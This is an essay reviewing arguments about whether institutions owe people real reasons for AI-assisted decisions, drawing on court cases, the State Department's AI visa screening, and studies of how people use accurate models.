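Officials have begun to use language models to write their reasons. In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, ruled on the force that immigration agents had used against protesters and journalists. She noted that one agent had given ChatGPT several images and a brief sentence about an encounter, and asked it to compile the narrative for a report. She thought this practice undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports didn't match the video.

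A report on the use of force is supposed to give the agent's own reasons for using it. ChatGPT had not been there and had almost no information about what happened, so it could only write what an agent in that situation might plausibly say. The result might have been a good justification, and even partly true, but nobody could rely on it to decide whether the agent deserved blame.

In October 2025, two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the US Senate that members of their staff had used AI tools to draft rulings. The judges had issued the rulings and later withdrawn them because of serious errors. Even if an appeal court had upheld either result on other grounds, the losing side would have had good reason to doubt that anyone had considered its arguments.

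In other cases the authority keeps its reasons vague. Pamuk describes the "Catch and Revoke" policy, which the US State Department announced in March 2025. An AI tool would search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups, and the department would cancel the visas of the students it flagged. The department reportedly cancelled 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It first cited a 1952 immigration law, and later mentioned only a check of criminal records. Students did not see the evidence, and the government did not explain how it used the tool.

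A student in this position cannot contest the decision, because she doesn't know whether to defend her posts or her police record. Publishing the phrases the department's tool looks for would not help much. Pamuk asks for a justification of the whole system, but the student also needs the evidence in her own case. The change in the official reason suggests that something may be wrong, though it does not prove that either reason was false.

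### The price of giving real reasons

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to focus on reasons when a model is accurate. Buijsman sets out their case before replying to it. Alex John London argues that hospitals harm patients if they choose a less accurate system because it is easier to explain. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma hold that doctors can be justified in trusting a system that is reliable enough, provided experts also consider its inputs relevant. Maya Krishnan adds that developers can find and reduce bias by looking at results, without an interpretable model.

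Buijsman replies on their own terms, with evidence of what happens when people use accurate systems. In one experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a system that was right 86 percent of the time. They were right 53.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for a group without help, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates. Those using a system that was 85 percent accurate did worse than those using one that was 75 percent accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

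These results show that we cannot judge how good the final decisions will be from a model's accuracy. It is less clear that they support giving explanations. Someone who cares only about accuracy could reply that the hotel-review system would have done best with no people involved. Buijsman also concedes that showing people lists of important features or "what if" statements has done little to improve their decisions, though explanations designed for a particular task helped in a few studies. The more persuasive argument for explanations is that an institution will find it harder to learn from complaints if it cannot say why it refused people, so a system that is more accurate at first may not stay that way.

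Buijsman accepts that the argument from outcomes no longer counts against an opaque system if the system still produces better results after all this. The remaining objections would then be about autonomy and legitimacy. *No right to an explanation* doubts that these objections support a general right to an explanation either, and argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

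A duty to give actual reasons could also lead institutions to switch to simpler, less accurate models or to say as little as possible. The first worry is often exaggerated for lending, where interpretable models have done well, but it is serious for medical images. Buijsman proposes keeping the opaque model but changing what it is used for. A health insurer described by Zerilli and colleagues lets a model automatically approve claims that score highly enough. An employee assesses the remaining claims without seeing any advice from the model, so she can give her own reasons if she rejects one. Similarly, a program for diagnosing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which tests to run, and the doctor can then explain the diagnosis from the test results.

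This is a good design, but the model still affects who gets rejected. Suppose it automatically approves 80 percent of claims from one group and 40 percent from another, and employees reject a tenth of the rest. They will reject 2 percent of the first group's claims and 6 percent of the second's, even if the claims are equally good. Each employee could explain every rejection sincerely and faithfully, and none of the explanations would mention the model. The insurer would have to compare the groups' results to find the problem.

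Vredenburgh considers a version of the same objection, that a simple explanation may be too inaccurate to use, while a detailed one may be too expensive to produce and too hard to understand. She answers that institutions should describe their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to ask which form or signature was missing. The notices may have been accurate, but people couldn't use them without help from someone who knew the system.

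Vredenburgh allows the general description to come from a simplified model that is only approximately true. This is risky because such a model can badly mislead someone whose case it fits poorly. But when the stakes are high and an institution is imposing a harm on people or withholding something they are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave them unable to learn how to comply. She allows more abstract explanations when an institution is distributing benefits, as long as everyone competing for them is equally well informed. She treats credit as closer to an entitlement, which fits the US rule that lenders must explain every refusal, whereas employers must justify their hiring only when there is evidence of discrimination.

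Where giving reasons is optional, there is a real danger that decision-makers will give none. A lender that could choose between a risky explanation and none would often choose none, and after the census case a cautious official might write fewer emails. Where the law requires reasons, however, staying silent breaks the law. Regulation B requires specific reasons, and a court cannot uphold an agency's action if the agency discloses no ground for it. A lender that doesn't know why its model refused Steve can still investigate, have an employee decide the case afresh, or use a model it understands. If it does none of these, the burden it objects to is the work of finding out how it decided his case.
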